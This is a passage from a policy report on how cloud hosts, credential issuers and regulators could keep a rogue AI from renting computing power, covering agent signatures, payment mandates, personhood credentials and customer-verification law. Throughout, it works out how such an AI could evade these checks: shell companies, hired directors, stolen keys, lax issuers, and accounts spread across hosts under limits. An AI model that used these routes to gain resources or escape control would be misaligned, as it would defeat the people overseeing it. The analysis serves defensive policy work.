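A successful check proves that somebody holding Fernhill's private key signed those parts. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. Larkfield could publish a key on its own domain and pass. If hosts blocked that domain, Larkfield could register another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to let honest agents identify themselves to websites. A signature also doesn't prove that a language model sent the request, since an ordinary script can use an agent's identity too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

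The minimum signature is also poorly suited to orders because it covers the host's domain but not the content of the request. Anyone who obtained a signed request could attach its signature to a different order at the same host until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute. To tie the signature to an order for eight servers, the agent must also sign a digest of the order. This is optional in the draft because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a host could require it.

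### For whom an agent acts

A host that recognises Fernhill still doesn't know which business Fernhill's agent is working for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that a person create a digital authorisation for a particular agent. A third party can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. A bakery owner might authorise Fernhill's agent to spend up to $500 on servers before the end of the month, and the host would refuse an order for $600.

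Limits on single orders are not enough. JertLinc's agent kept repeating the same order, and each one might have fallen within a limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that also enforces a limit on the total. The protocol sets aside part of the remaining allowance before it issues a single-use credential for the next action.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of label, an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. The identifier would also link to records on the underlying model. A host could then block one misbehaving session without blocking everything Fernhill runs, and look up the model's known faults. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where a system can have a large effect, for instance by making financial transactions, which would include renting servers.

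Their scheme relies on whoever deploys the system to attach the identifier. A rogue AI that starts a copy of itself on a rented server is its own deployer, so the copy would have no identifier, or a false one. Delegation has a similar weakness, because Larkfield's hired director could sign an authorisation. The host would at least have his name and a record of what he had authorised, which would make him easier to question and perhaps more expensive to hire.

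### Payment credentials

Card networks and Google have built versions of these ideas for shopping. Cloudflare (2025) announced that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol would use Web Bot Auth so that merchants could identify agents, and Mastercard's Agent Pay is also built on it. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, in both systems the agent's developer signs the requests, a company such as Cloudflare can check the signatures for the merchant, and the card network can link the purchase to a cardholder. Mastercard also wants agents to pay with tokens, which are numbers that stand in for the consumer's chosen card (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026)).

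In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. The protocol ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, so a changed order no longer matches. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a check that each mandate is used only once, because several copies might otherwise go through at the same time. For example, an agent with permission to rent eight servers could rent sixteen if two copies of the mandate went through.

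| Scheme | What the credential connects | Who vouches | Who bears a disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed request and a known agent; the network can add the cardholder | The agent's developer and Visa | Often the merchant, under ordinary card rules |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A signed request, a known agent and a token for the consumer's card | The agent's developer and Mastercard | Often the merchant, under ordinary card rules |
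| Google Agent Payments Protocol | The user's permission and the contents of one transaction | The user who signs the mandate | Depends on how the user pays; the mandate and receipt are evidence |

Cloudflare's Bryan Becker argued in November 2026 that websites now absorb the cost when a customer disputes an agent's purchase (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare has an interest in this claim because it sells tools to those websites, but if Becker is right, hosts have a financial reason to ask for better credentials. That reason is weakest when the customer is a rogue AI that earns its own money and pays its rent on time, because nobody would dispute the charge.

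A payment credential helps with isolation mainly because it can be traced to a cardholder whom a bank has identified. Some newer products make this link optional. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service that gives users a permanent web address to assign to agents as an identity, and a stablecoin wallet that users fund by bank transfer. Users can stay pseudonymous, and spending limits are optional. The bank behind the transfer would still know who the user is, but the host renting out the servers might not.

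### Adoption in late 2026

Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. One product was advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

More companies now sign their agents' requests, though often only in part. Rijo reports that Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep relying on network addresses by default. Amazon's service for running agents uses one signing key for all customers, so a website can tell that a request came from Amazon but not which customer sent it. Amazon plans to give customers separate keys.

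Meta began signing requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures and found relatively few of them, though he gave no percentage. He therefore advised websites to keep using browser fingerprints (Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). DataDome sells fingerprinting, so it has an interest in that advice, but a low count would be expected two weeks into an unannounced test.

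Payment schemes are at a similar stage. In November 2026 Visa released a new version of a wallet for agents (PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026)). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard, because probably none will. A host may therefore have to accept several kinds of credential, and a rogue AI could choose whichever is easiest to get.

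### Customers who do not sign

A rogue AI can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major hold that a website can infer nothing from a missing signature, since the sender might be a person, an honest program or software evading checks. They add that their protocol gives no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. A host that wants authentication to keep out a rogue AI must therefore add its own rule, such as a stricter limit for customers without a credential.

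The earlier model shows what such a rule could achieve. There, the AI held 240 chips in 30 accounts of eight chips each. If hosts limited unsigned customers to two chips, the same 30 accounts would give it 60, well below the 100 it needed. A limit on every new customer would do the same, but honest newcomers with credentials would no longer have to wait for a larger order. If the AI got credentials for seven of its 30 accounts, however, it would be back above 100:

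7 × 8 + 23 × 2 = 102

An AI that needs only one small account would hardly notice the limit. For the others, the rule works if four things are true:

- Most honest agents carry credentials.
- Hosts limit or check customers without them, and this costs the AI something.
- Issuers rarely give credentials to a rogue AI.
- A bad credential stops working quickly.

### Enough honest agents have to sign

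The evidence from late 2026 counts against this, because even the companies that sign their traffic sign only a fraction of it. A host might have 100,000 new customers, 20,000 of whom use an agent to open the account. If 5% of those agents signed, 19,000 honest customers would look just like the rogue AI. A human review cost $14 per customer in the study of DNA customers mentioned earlier, so at that rate checking them all would cost $266,000. If 99% signed, 200 would remain and the reviews would cost $2,800.

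A host can require signatures on its own sign-up form without waiting for the rest of the web to adopt them. Its customers are more technical than most, and cloud customers' programs already present secret keys when they order servers through an existing account, so only signing to open an account would be unfamiliar.

A harder problem is that people don't sign either. The other 80,000 customers fill in the form by hand, and an AI that passes for one of them avoids the rule for agents. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that agents working inside a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. The host then has to rely on bot detection, with the errors described in the previous section, or ask people for proof too.

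### Hosts have to limit the rest

Hosts compete for AI customers and lose revenue when they turn them away. Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Becker argues that websites can't go on blocking automated visitors once they make up most of the traffic. The share of agents among server customers may be quite different from their share of website traffic, but the commercial pressure is similar.

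Cloudflare is one of the main promoters of signed identities, but it also supplies customers it can't identify, for fear of losing them. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque argue in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent stuck at a sign-up page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". They explain that an agent can put a program on Cloudflare's network at once, without signing up, and keep it running for 60 minutes. Cloudflare then deletes the account unless a person has claimed it by signing in or signing up.

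The same product is a reasonable model for limiting unidentified accounts, because it ends each one after an hour without having to detect anything. An AI that wanted one such account running at all times would have to open 24 a day, which Cloudflare could notice. The accounts provide space for small programs, not the graphics processors a large model needs, although a small program can still relay traffic.

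Loosemore recommends spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything important, because these still work when software arrives with no evidence of who sent it. The cap would restrain Larkfield, but the confirmation wouldn't if it went to an email address the AI controlled.

Even good limits on unsigned agents do little to hinder an AI if a few hosts with plenty of processors don't apply them. A supplier can gain by adopting signatures early, since they help it tell good agents from bad, but it gains much less from limiting unsigned agents while its competitors don't.

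### Issuers have to be sound

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity layer lets a website identify a visitor but not judge whether to admit it. That judgment depends on what the issuer checked before vouching for the agent. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, promises that signing will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. A signature can show that a request came through Browserbase but not what anyone intends, and the firm earns money from the customers it vouches for.

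Fernhill has the same conflict. If it gives Larkfield an agent after checking only an email address, the host will see a valid signature from a company it trusts. Fernhill is then a negligent supplier of access to other suppliers. The host may be an unwitting supplier that took what looked like reasonable care, much like a provider that rents to a reseller.

Cloudflare vets some signers. Lee's *The age of agents* describes a programme that examines whether bots are open about who they are and what they do. Operators can also apply to join a separate list of signed agents. This vetting gives a host better grounds for trusting Fernhill, but an audit of Fernhill wouldn't necessarily examine each of its customers.

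When hosts rely on a few issuers to vet AI customers, the weakest link moves from the hosts to the issuers. Suppose twenty hosts all accept credentials from any of ten issuers, and each issuer has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a rogue AI. If the AI applied to all ten and their mistakes were independent, it would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one credential that worked at all twenty hosts. If one of the ten issuers had a 50% chance of approving it, the AI's overall chance would be 54%.

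Ten issuers are still easier to test than thousands of hosts. A regulator could send invented customers to each issuer, as the researchers did with sellers of shell companies, and hosts could stop accepting credentials from the ones that failed. An issuer has much to lose, because its signature is worthless once hosts ignore it. Governments could threaten sanctions against an issuer that knowingly vouched for criminals, but they would need tests and complaints before they could act against a careless one.

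Credentials can be stolen even when the issuer is careful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used login details they had found exposed, and an agent that can find passwords may also find private keys. Fernhill can make theft harder by keeping the key in protected hardware and letting agents request signatures without holding it. An intruder who controls an agent could still request signatures through it, so each credential would still need limits on what it permits.

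### Bad credentials have to stop working

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If somebody steals Fernhill's key, Fernhill can remove it from the directory, but each host will keep accepting the key until that host refreshes its saved copy of the directory. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets hosts keep a copy for up to a day. A host also keeps its saved copy if the directory is unreachable, so that an ordinary breakdown doesn't disable honest agents. An attacker who knocked the directory offline might therefore keep a stolen key working longer.

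A day is a long time for an AI that can copy itself to another server in minutes. Hosts could refresh more often, and issuers could replace long-lasting permissions with ones that expire after an hour. Neither change would close an account the AI had already opened. The host can switch off the servers on that account immediately, but only if someone tells it to, and the protocol gives Fernhill no way to warn hosts.

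Withdrawing a shared key also cuts off every honest customer who relies on it. An issuer in Amazon's position would hesitate to disable thousands of agents because one looked suspicious. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now lets websites act against a single user of a shared agent through a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for that user. This makes it easier to respond quickly, but an AI that could open a new account with the same operator would get a new code.

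### Credentials for people

A rogue AI can pose as a person, so rules for agents work better if people can prove they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets its holder prove to a service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person only one. The holder would use a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link the pseudonyms.

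A host could then offer a larger account to anyone with either a personhood credential or an agent credential traceable to an accountable party. Larkfield's AI could not get a personhood credential, so it would have to borrow one. That could seriously hinder it from holding many accounts at a few hosts. If each person could open only one account per host, a network like Funnull would need at least 85 people to hold 170 accounts across two hosts.

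The credential is a much smaller obstacle to an AI that spreads its accounts across hosts. One accomplice could open an account at each of 13 hosts, and at eight chips per account the AI would have 104. The hosts couldn't discover that the same person held all 13 accounts, because the credential is designed to prevent them from finding out. Adding up purchases across sellers might have exposed the pattern in the tests of radioactive material and DNA, but it requires some way to link a customer's orders.

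Privacy is the main reason to accept this weakness. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, since websites could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. An agent that gives every website its user's name could reveal far more about that user's life than one order for servers does.

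Personhood credentials face objections even if the pseudonyms work perfectly. People without accepted documents might not get a credential, and an issuer that could refuse or withdraw credentials would have power over who can use the internet. Having more than one issuer would reduce that power, but some people would then have several credentials, and a rogue AI's helpers would have more places to apply.

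Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol meant to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users (Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). Its value for isolating an AI would depend on who decides which traffic is legitimate, because a careless decision-maker would be another lax issuer.

A host selling eight servers doesn't need to settle these questions for the whole web. It already has billing details for most customers, and asking for a name before a large order is less intrusive than asking for one to read a page. It could accept pseudonymous credentials for small accounts and require a named, accountable person for larger ones. Larkfield could still send its hired director to pass that check, but he would then have to put his name to each large order.

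## Legal duties of suppliers that did not know

The law usually doesn't require a host to ask Larkfield's director for his name before a large order. Several bodies of law cover suppliers that unknowingly serve the wrong customer, but they require different levels of care. Some give a supplier a reason to find out whom it serves, while others make it legally safer not to ask.

### Four standards of knowledge

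US sanctions law is the hardest on a supplier that did not know, because its strict civil liability applies whatever the firm knew. In July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay the US Treasury $134,523 over orders that its screening software had let through. The software had missed a delivery address in "Krimea", for example, because of the spelling. Strict liability gives firms a reason to check new customers, but it can discourage them from searching old accounts, where they might find violations that nobody else would have discovered. The Treasury offsets this by roughly halving the starting penalty for firms that report themselves, as Amazon had. EU sanctions are milder because they exempt a firm that did not know it was breaking them and had no reasonable cause to suspect it, which protects unwitting suppliers but not negligent ones.

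US export rules require some licences because of what an item is and where it is going, whatever the seller knows. Other controls concern how the buyer will use the item, and these apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which is defined broadly. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security proposal for cloud providers that borrows from the export rules, counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness if a person wilfully avoids the facts, so a supplier that does this can be as liable as one that knew.

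The rules are more lenient with a negligent seller. The bureau, which runs US export controls, tells exporters to inquire when they notice a warning sign, but otherwise they generally have no duty to verify what a customer tells them. Janford was a property company, which was a warning sign to any seller who knew it but not to one who had never asked about its business. The bureau's guidance forbids exporters to cut off information that would normally reach them, but it is hard to prove that a seller deliberately avoided asking a question.

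The bureau tried to narrow this gap in September 2025 by extending its restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* notes that the rule added a warning sign that "creates an affirmative duty" for exporters. An exporter who learns that a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's share is. Six weeks later the government suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register.

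Banks have to investigate customers even if nothing looks wrong. US law gives them duties much like those in FATF's Recommendation 10, and requires them to report suspicious activity. A bank can break these rules without ever serving a criminal, and a bank that followed them is much safer if a customer turns out to be a criminal. Egan and Heim describe how few banks complied with the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. But this standard rewards banks for proving that they followed the procedure, which may be one reason why the banks in the email experiments treated risky and ordinary companies so similarly.

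Hosts in the EU have the most protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores until the host has actual knowledge of it, provided that it then acts promptly. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor customers. This standard encourages the position of Aurologic's chief executive, who told journalists he would act only if the authorities formally contacted him. Hosts have a good reason to answer complaints but very little reason to look for bad customers nobody complains about. The Act does let a host investigate voluntarily without losing its protection.

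| Standard | Unwitting supplier | Negligent supplier | Wilfully blind supplier | Willing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions (civil) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| US export controls that depend on knowledge | Not liable | Usually liable only if it ignored a warning sign | Liable | Liable |
| Customer due diligence for banks | Not liable if it followed the procedure | Liable | Liable | Liable |
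| EU protection for hosts until notice | Protected | Usually protected | Depends on what others can prove it knew | Liable |

Each of these standards depends on some other rule that defines what is forbidden, such as a sanctions list, an export control or a law against fraud. None of them forbids renting servers to an AI that no responsible person controls. If there was nothing legally wrong with Larkfield's director or money, and its servers were not used for anything illegal, the host might have broken no law by serving it, however careless the host had been. Even strict liability would apply only once a government had listed Larkfield.

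### Customer checks for computing providers

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would require large cloud providers to check their customers, as banks do. It would apply to customers who used at least as much computing as it took to train models such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate the number of operations from a bill without opening the customer's files. They would verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. They would also watch for customers approaching the threshold and for use that did not match the stated purpose.

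The threshold keeps costs low, because only a few customers of a few large providers would reach it. A rough calculation shows how far below it a rogue AI could stay. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the AI in the earlier model had the 100 chips it needed, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The time it would take to reach the threshold is:

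2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years

Egan and Heim wanted governments to review the threshold regularly. More efficient training methods might justify lowering it, but it would have to fall very far to cover such an AI.

Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers in 2024. They noted that the US government was starting to require checks on foreign customers, and proposed that providers also verify domestic customers working at the scale of the most advanced models. The proposal would also cover AI companies that run their own data centres, even if they called the use internal. As one example of enforcement, they suggested that a provider could disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. This closely fits the case of a rogue AI, but the provider would still have to find it. Their measures concentrate on workloads that cost tens of millions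 of dollars or more, which is far more than the cost of a few rented servers.

By contrast, the US rule proposed in January 2024 sets no minimum size for identity checks and covers free trials, virtual servers and services that relay traffic. US providers and their US resellers would have to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address. They would also have to make their foreign resellers run similar checks. A company's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%, would go through the same process.

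But providers would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign owners. If Larkfield were a Delaware company and its hired director an American, the host would only have to record what he told it. An AI with no director might claim to be American. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognized this problem and asked the public whether the data would let providers tell foreign customers from others. The rule also leaves out foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so Larkfield could rent from one without any check under the rule.

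The rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026. President Trump also removed part of its legal basis in January 2025, when he revoked the executive order behind the duty to report foreign customers who train large models. The identity checks rest on an order from his first term, so the government could still adopt them.

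The US extended its export controls to rented computing on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The US had treated such rental as outside those controls since 2009, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies after the chips arrive also needs a licence. Exporters, foreign data centres and foreign chipmakers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them.

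Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors. The measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder for one company to stay under the threshold by splitting a large order. An AI with 100 chips would be far below the threshold. It also has no headquarters in the ordinary sense, and its shell company could be based wherever the rule does not apply.

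| Proposal or rule | Who has to check | Which customers | What falls outside | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Providers with enough chips to reach the threshold | Those near or above GPT-4's training computing | Small hosts, small customers and most chip sellers | Proposal |
| Heim and colleagues | Computing providers, including AI companies' own data centres | Foreign and domestic customers at the frontier | Small workloads, ready-made AI services and chip sellers | Proposal |
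| US cloud rule of January 2024 | US providers and US resellers of any size; foreign resellers through their US suppliers | Foreign customers and owners, however small | Verification of US customers, foreign subsidiaries and chip sellers | Proposed, not in force |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters, foreign data centres and foreign chipmakers | Companies based in embargoed countries or Macau, above about 760 H100s | Smaller amounts, customers based elsewhere and sales within the US | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

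Hardware sellers have duties mainly when chips cross a border. Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to check a customer's corporate structure and where its parent company is based. In January 2026 the US made certain chip sales to China conditional on the recipient using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). None of this applies to a dealer in Texas who sells 100 processors to a company in Ohio.

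Governments wrote these rules with China and foreign hackers in mind. To cover a rogue AI, a rule would have to combine the low threshold of the 2024 proposal with the domestic checks that Heim and colleagues suggest. Such a rule would affect far more honest customers than either measure alone.

### Registers of beneficial owners

A host could find out who owns Larkfield more easily if a government had already checked. The three largest Western efforts to record owners have diverged.

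The United States began collecting company owners' names in January 2024, in a database that was never open to the public. Companies certified their own entries. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, including Delaware shell companies of the kind that were easy to buy in the email experiments. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report.

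Britain has moved towards verification. Its register has been public since 2016, and a 2023 law gave the registrar powers to query and reject entries. New directors have had to prove their identity since 18 November 2025, with existing directors and owners phased in over the following year. This makes it harder for an AI to invent a director, though Larkfield's hired director would still pass the check.

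A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers of company owners to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this general access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, and requires registers to verify entries, under deadlines that run into 2027. Banks can consult the registers for the customer checks that the law requires of them. A cloud host has no legal duty to make such checks, so it may have to show why it needs access.

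A law that required hosts to identify beneficial owners would therefore work better in Britain, where a host could start from a verified name, than in the United States, where it would have to ask the customer, who might lie.

### What the checks cost

Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimates come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has a reason to stress the burden. FinCEN, the US agency that enforces the rules, had a budget of $229 million for 2024. If the US estimate is roughly right, institutions spent about 180 times that amount on compliance.

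Egan and Heim expect most large customers of computing providers to have the necessary documents ready because their banks have already asked for them, which would make compliance easier for the providers. Small hosts would find it harder, since they need someone to write the procedures and answer the regulator however few customers they have. The January 2024 proposal would let US resellers adopt their provider's procedures to reduce this burden.

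Penalties can also lead firms to drop whole groups of customers. In a 2018 report on banks along the US border with Mexico, GAO estimated that about 80% of them limited or refused accounts for customers considered high-risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted closer oversight. Hosts might do the same with new companies, foreign directors or anyone who uses an AI agent to sign up. A refused founder would have no obvious remedy, although the 2024 proposal would require providers to plan for legitimate customers who fail verification.

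Storing customers' identity details puts every customer's privacy at risk in order to catch very few. If one customer in 100,000 is a rogue AI, a host would have to store the details of 99,999 others to have a chance of finding it, and a thief could steal them all at once. The bureau left national identification numbers out of its proposal because commenters said they would be too burdensome to verify. Egan and Heim limit monitoring to billing and basic usage data, partly because some providers sell "confidential" computing that prevents even the provider from seeing what a customer runs.

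Some industry groups also argued that the 2024 rule would encourage honest AI developers to use foreign providers to avoid identification, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) added that the rule could undermine trust in US cloud companies. These are opponents' predictions, and nobody has measured such a shift to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues, who favour oversight, also worry about this shift and consider adoption by many countries essential to prevent it.

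The stronger objection is that the government had not shown the checks would work. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the rule's scope far too broad and found no substantial evidence that it was likely to work. Even some early commenters who accepted identity checks in general thought capable attackers would evade them. The experiments with shell-company sellers partly support this view, but also suggest that supervision would help.

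### Penalties as a way to get screening

A government can penalise suppliers that failed to check their customers, as well as those that knew they were supplying an AI. Penalties for failing to check are meant to make suppliers screen, so penalties and screening need not be alternatives. The Bank of Boston's fine led other banks to file more reports, although they had known about the reporting duty for years. However, this was a single case without a comparison group, customers responded by becoming more evasive, and the extra reports may not have helped banks catch more criminals.

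How large a penalty has to be depends on what triggers it. Suppose a check costs $1.18 per customer, the price of the AI-assisted review of DNA customers mentioned earlier. One customer in 100,000 is a rogue AI, the check would stop it half the time, and the authorities discover one such case in ten. If the host is fined only when they discover that it served a rogue AI, the check pays for itself only if:

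fine × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.1 > $1.18

The fine would have to exceed about $2.4 million. A large cloud company could pay that, but a host with a dozen employees might go bankrupt before paying it in full, so the small host has little reason to prepare for the risk.

A regulator could instead pose as a customer and fine any host that skipped the check. A host with 1,000 new customers a year would save $1,180 by not checking. If the regulator tested one host in ten each year, a fine of $12,000 would outweigh that saving. The fine can be 200 times smaller because the regulator does not have to wait for a rogue AI to appear and be discovered. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever an omission is common but rarely leads to harm.

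Penalties for failing to look also give suppliers less reason to stay ignorant. Prosecutors have to show that a seller suspected something under the export rules, but only that it did not ask under a duty to check. The manager who told his technician to leave Larkfield alone could no longer defend himself by saying that he never had proof.

### Liability or shared checks

Some would go further and make hosts liable for the harm their customers do whenever the host was careless. The argument is that hosts know their own business best. A legislator who wrote a checklist in 2024 would probably have required a passport and a payment card, and account mules can supply both. Amazon could have found many of Funnull's accounts by comparing them with one another, which no checklist required. A host that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to look for such methods itself. Liability would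 also make a lax host pay for some of the harm its laxness causes others.

Its weakness is that refusing customers can be a cheaper way for a host to protect itself than examining them. With a fine of $2.4 million and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, an ordinary customer costs the host an expected $2.40 before any check. If a new company with a foreign director were a hundred times more likely to be a rogue AI, its expected cost would be $240. That could exceed the profit on a small account, in which case the host would turn away all such companies. The border banks may have made a similar calculation.

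Shared checks could lower the cost of verifying customers. A government, or the large providers together, could pay for a service that verified each customer once and confirmed the result to any host. Small hosts would no longer need their own specialists, and an honest founder would show her passport once instead of sending it to ten companies. The service could also detect that one customer was renting from 13 hosts, which no single host can see. Since an AI may need only one lax supplier, paying for checks at the firms least able to afford them could be the cheapest way to improve the whole system.

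Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict how much providers can tell each other, so a shared service would need official guidance or an exemption. It would also hold a lot of personal data, and its mistakes would affect every provider that relied on it.

A subsidy alone would probably not be enough, since even some DNA providers had turned down free screening tools, and a bulletproof host would do the same. It would be more promising to offer the shared check at little or no cost, require hosts to use it, and fine those that fail a test. Hosts that used it and acted quickly on complaints could be protected from larger claims, which would give them a reason to learn the truth about a customer instead of avoiding it. The 2024 proposal includes a limited version of this bargain, which would exempt a provider from the identity checks if it followed approved practices for preventing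 abuse.

A government can fine a host that has offices and customers in its territory, but it could enforce the duty on a careless host elsewhere only through the firms that supply the host's chips, internet addresses and network connections. If those firms had to confirm, before renewing a host's contract, that it had run the check, a host that skipped the check could lose those supplies even if it did not know whom it was serving.
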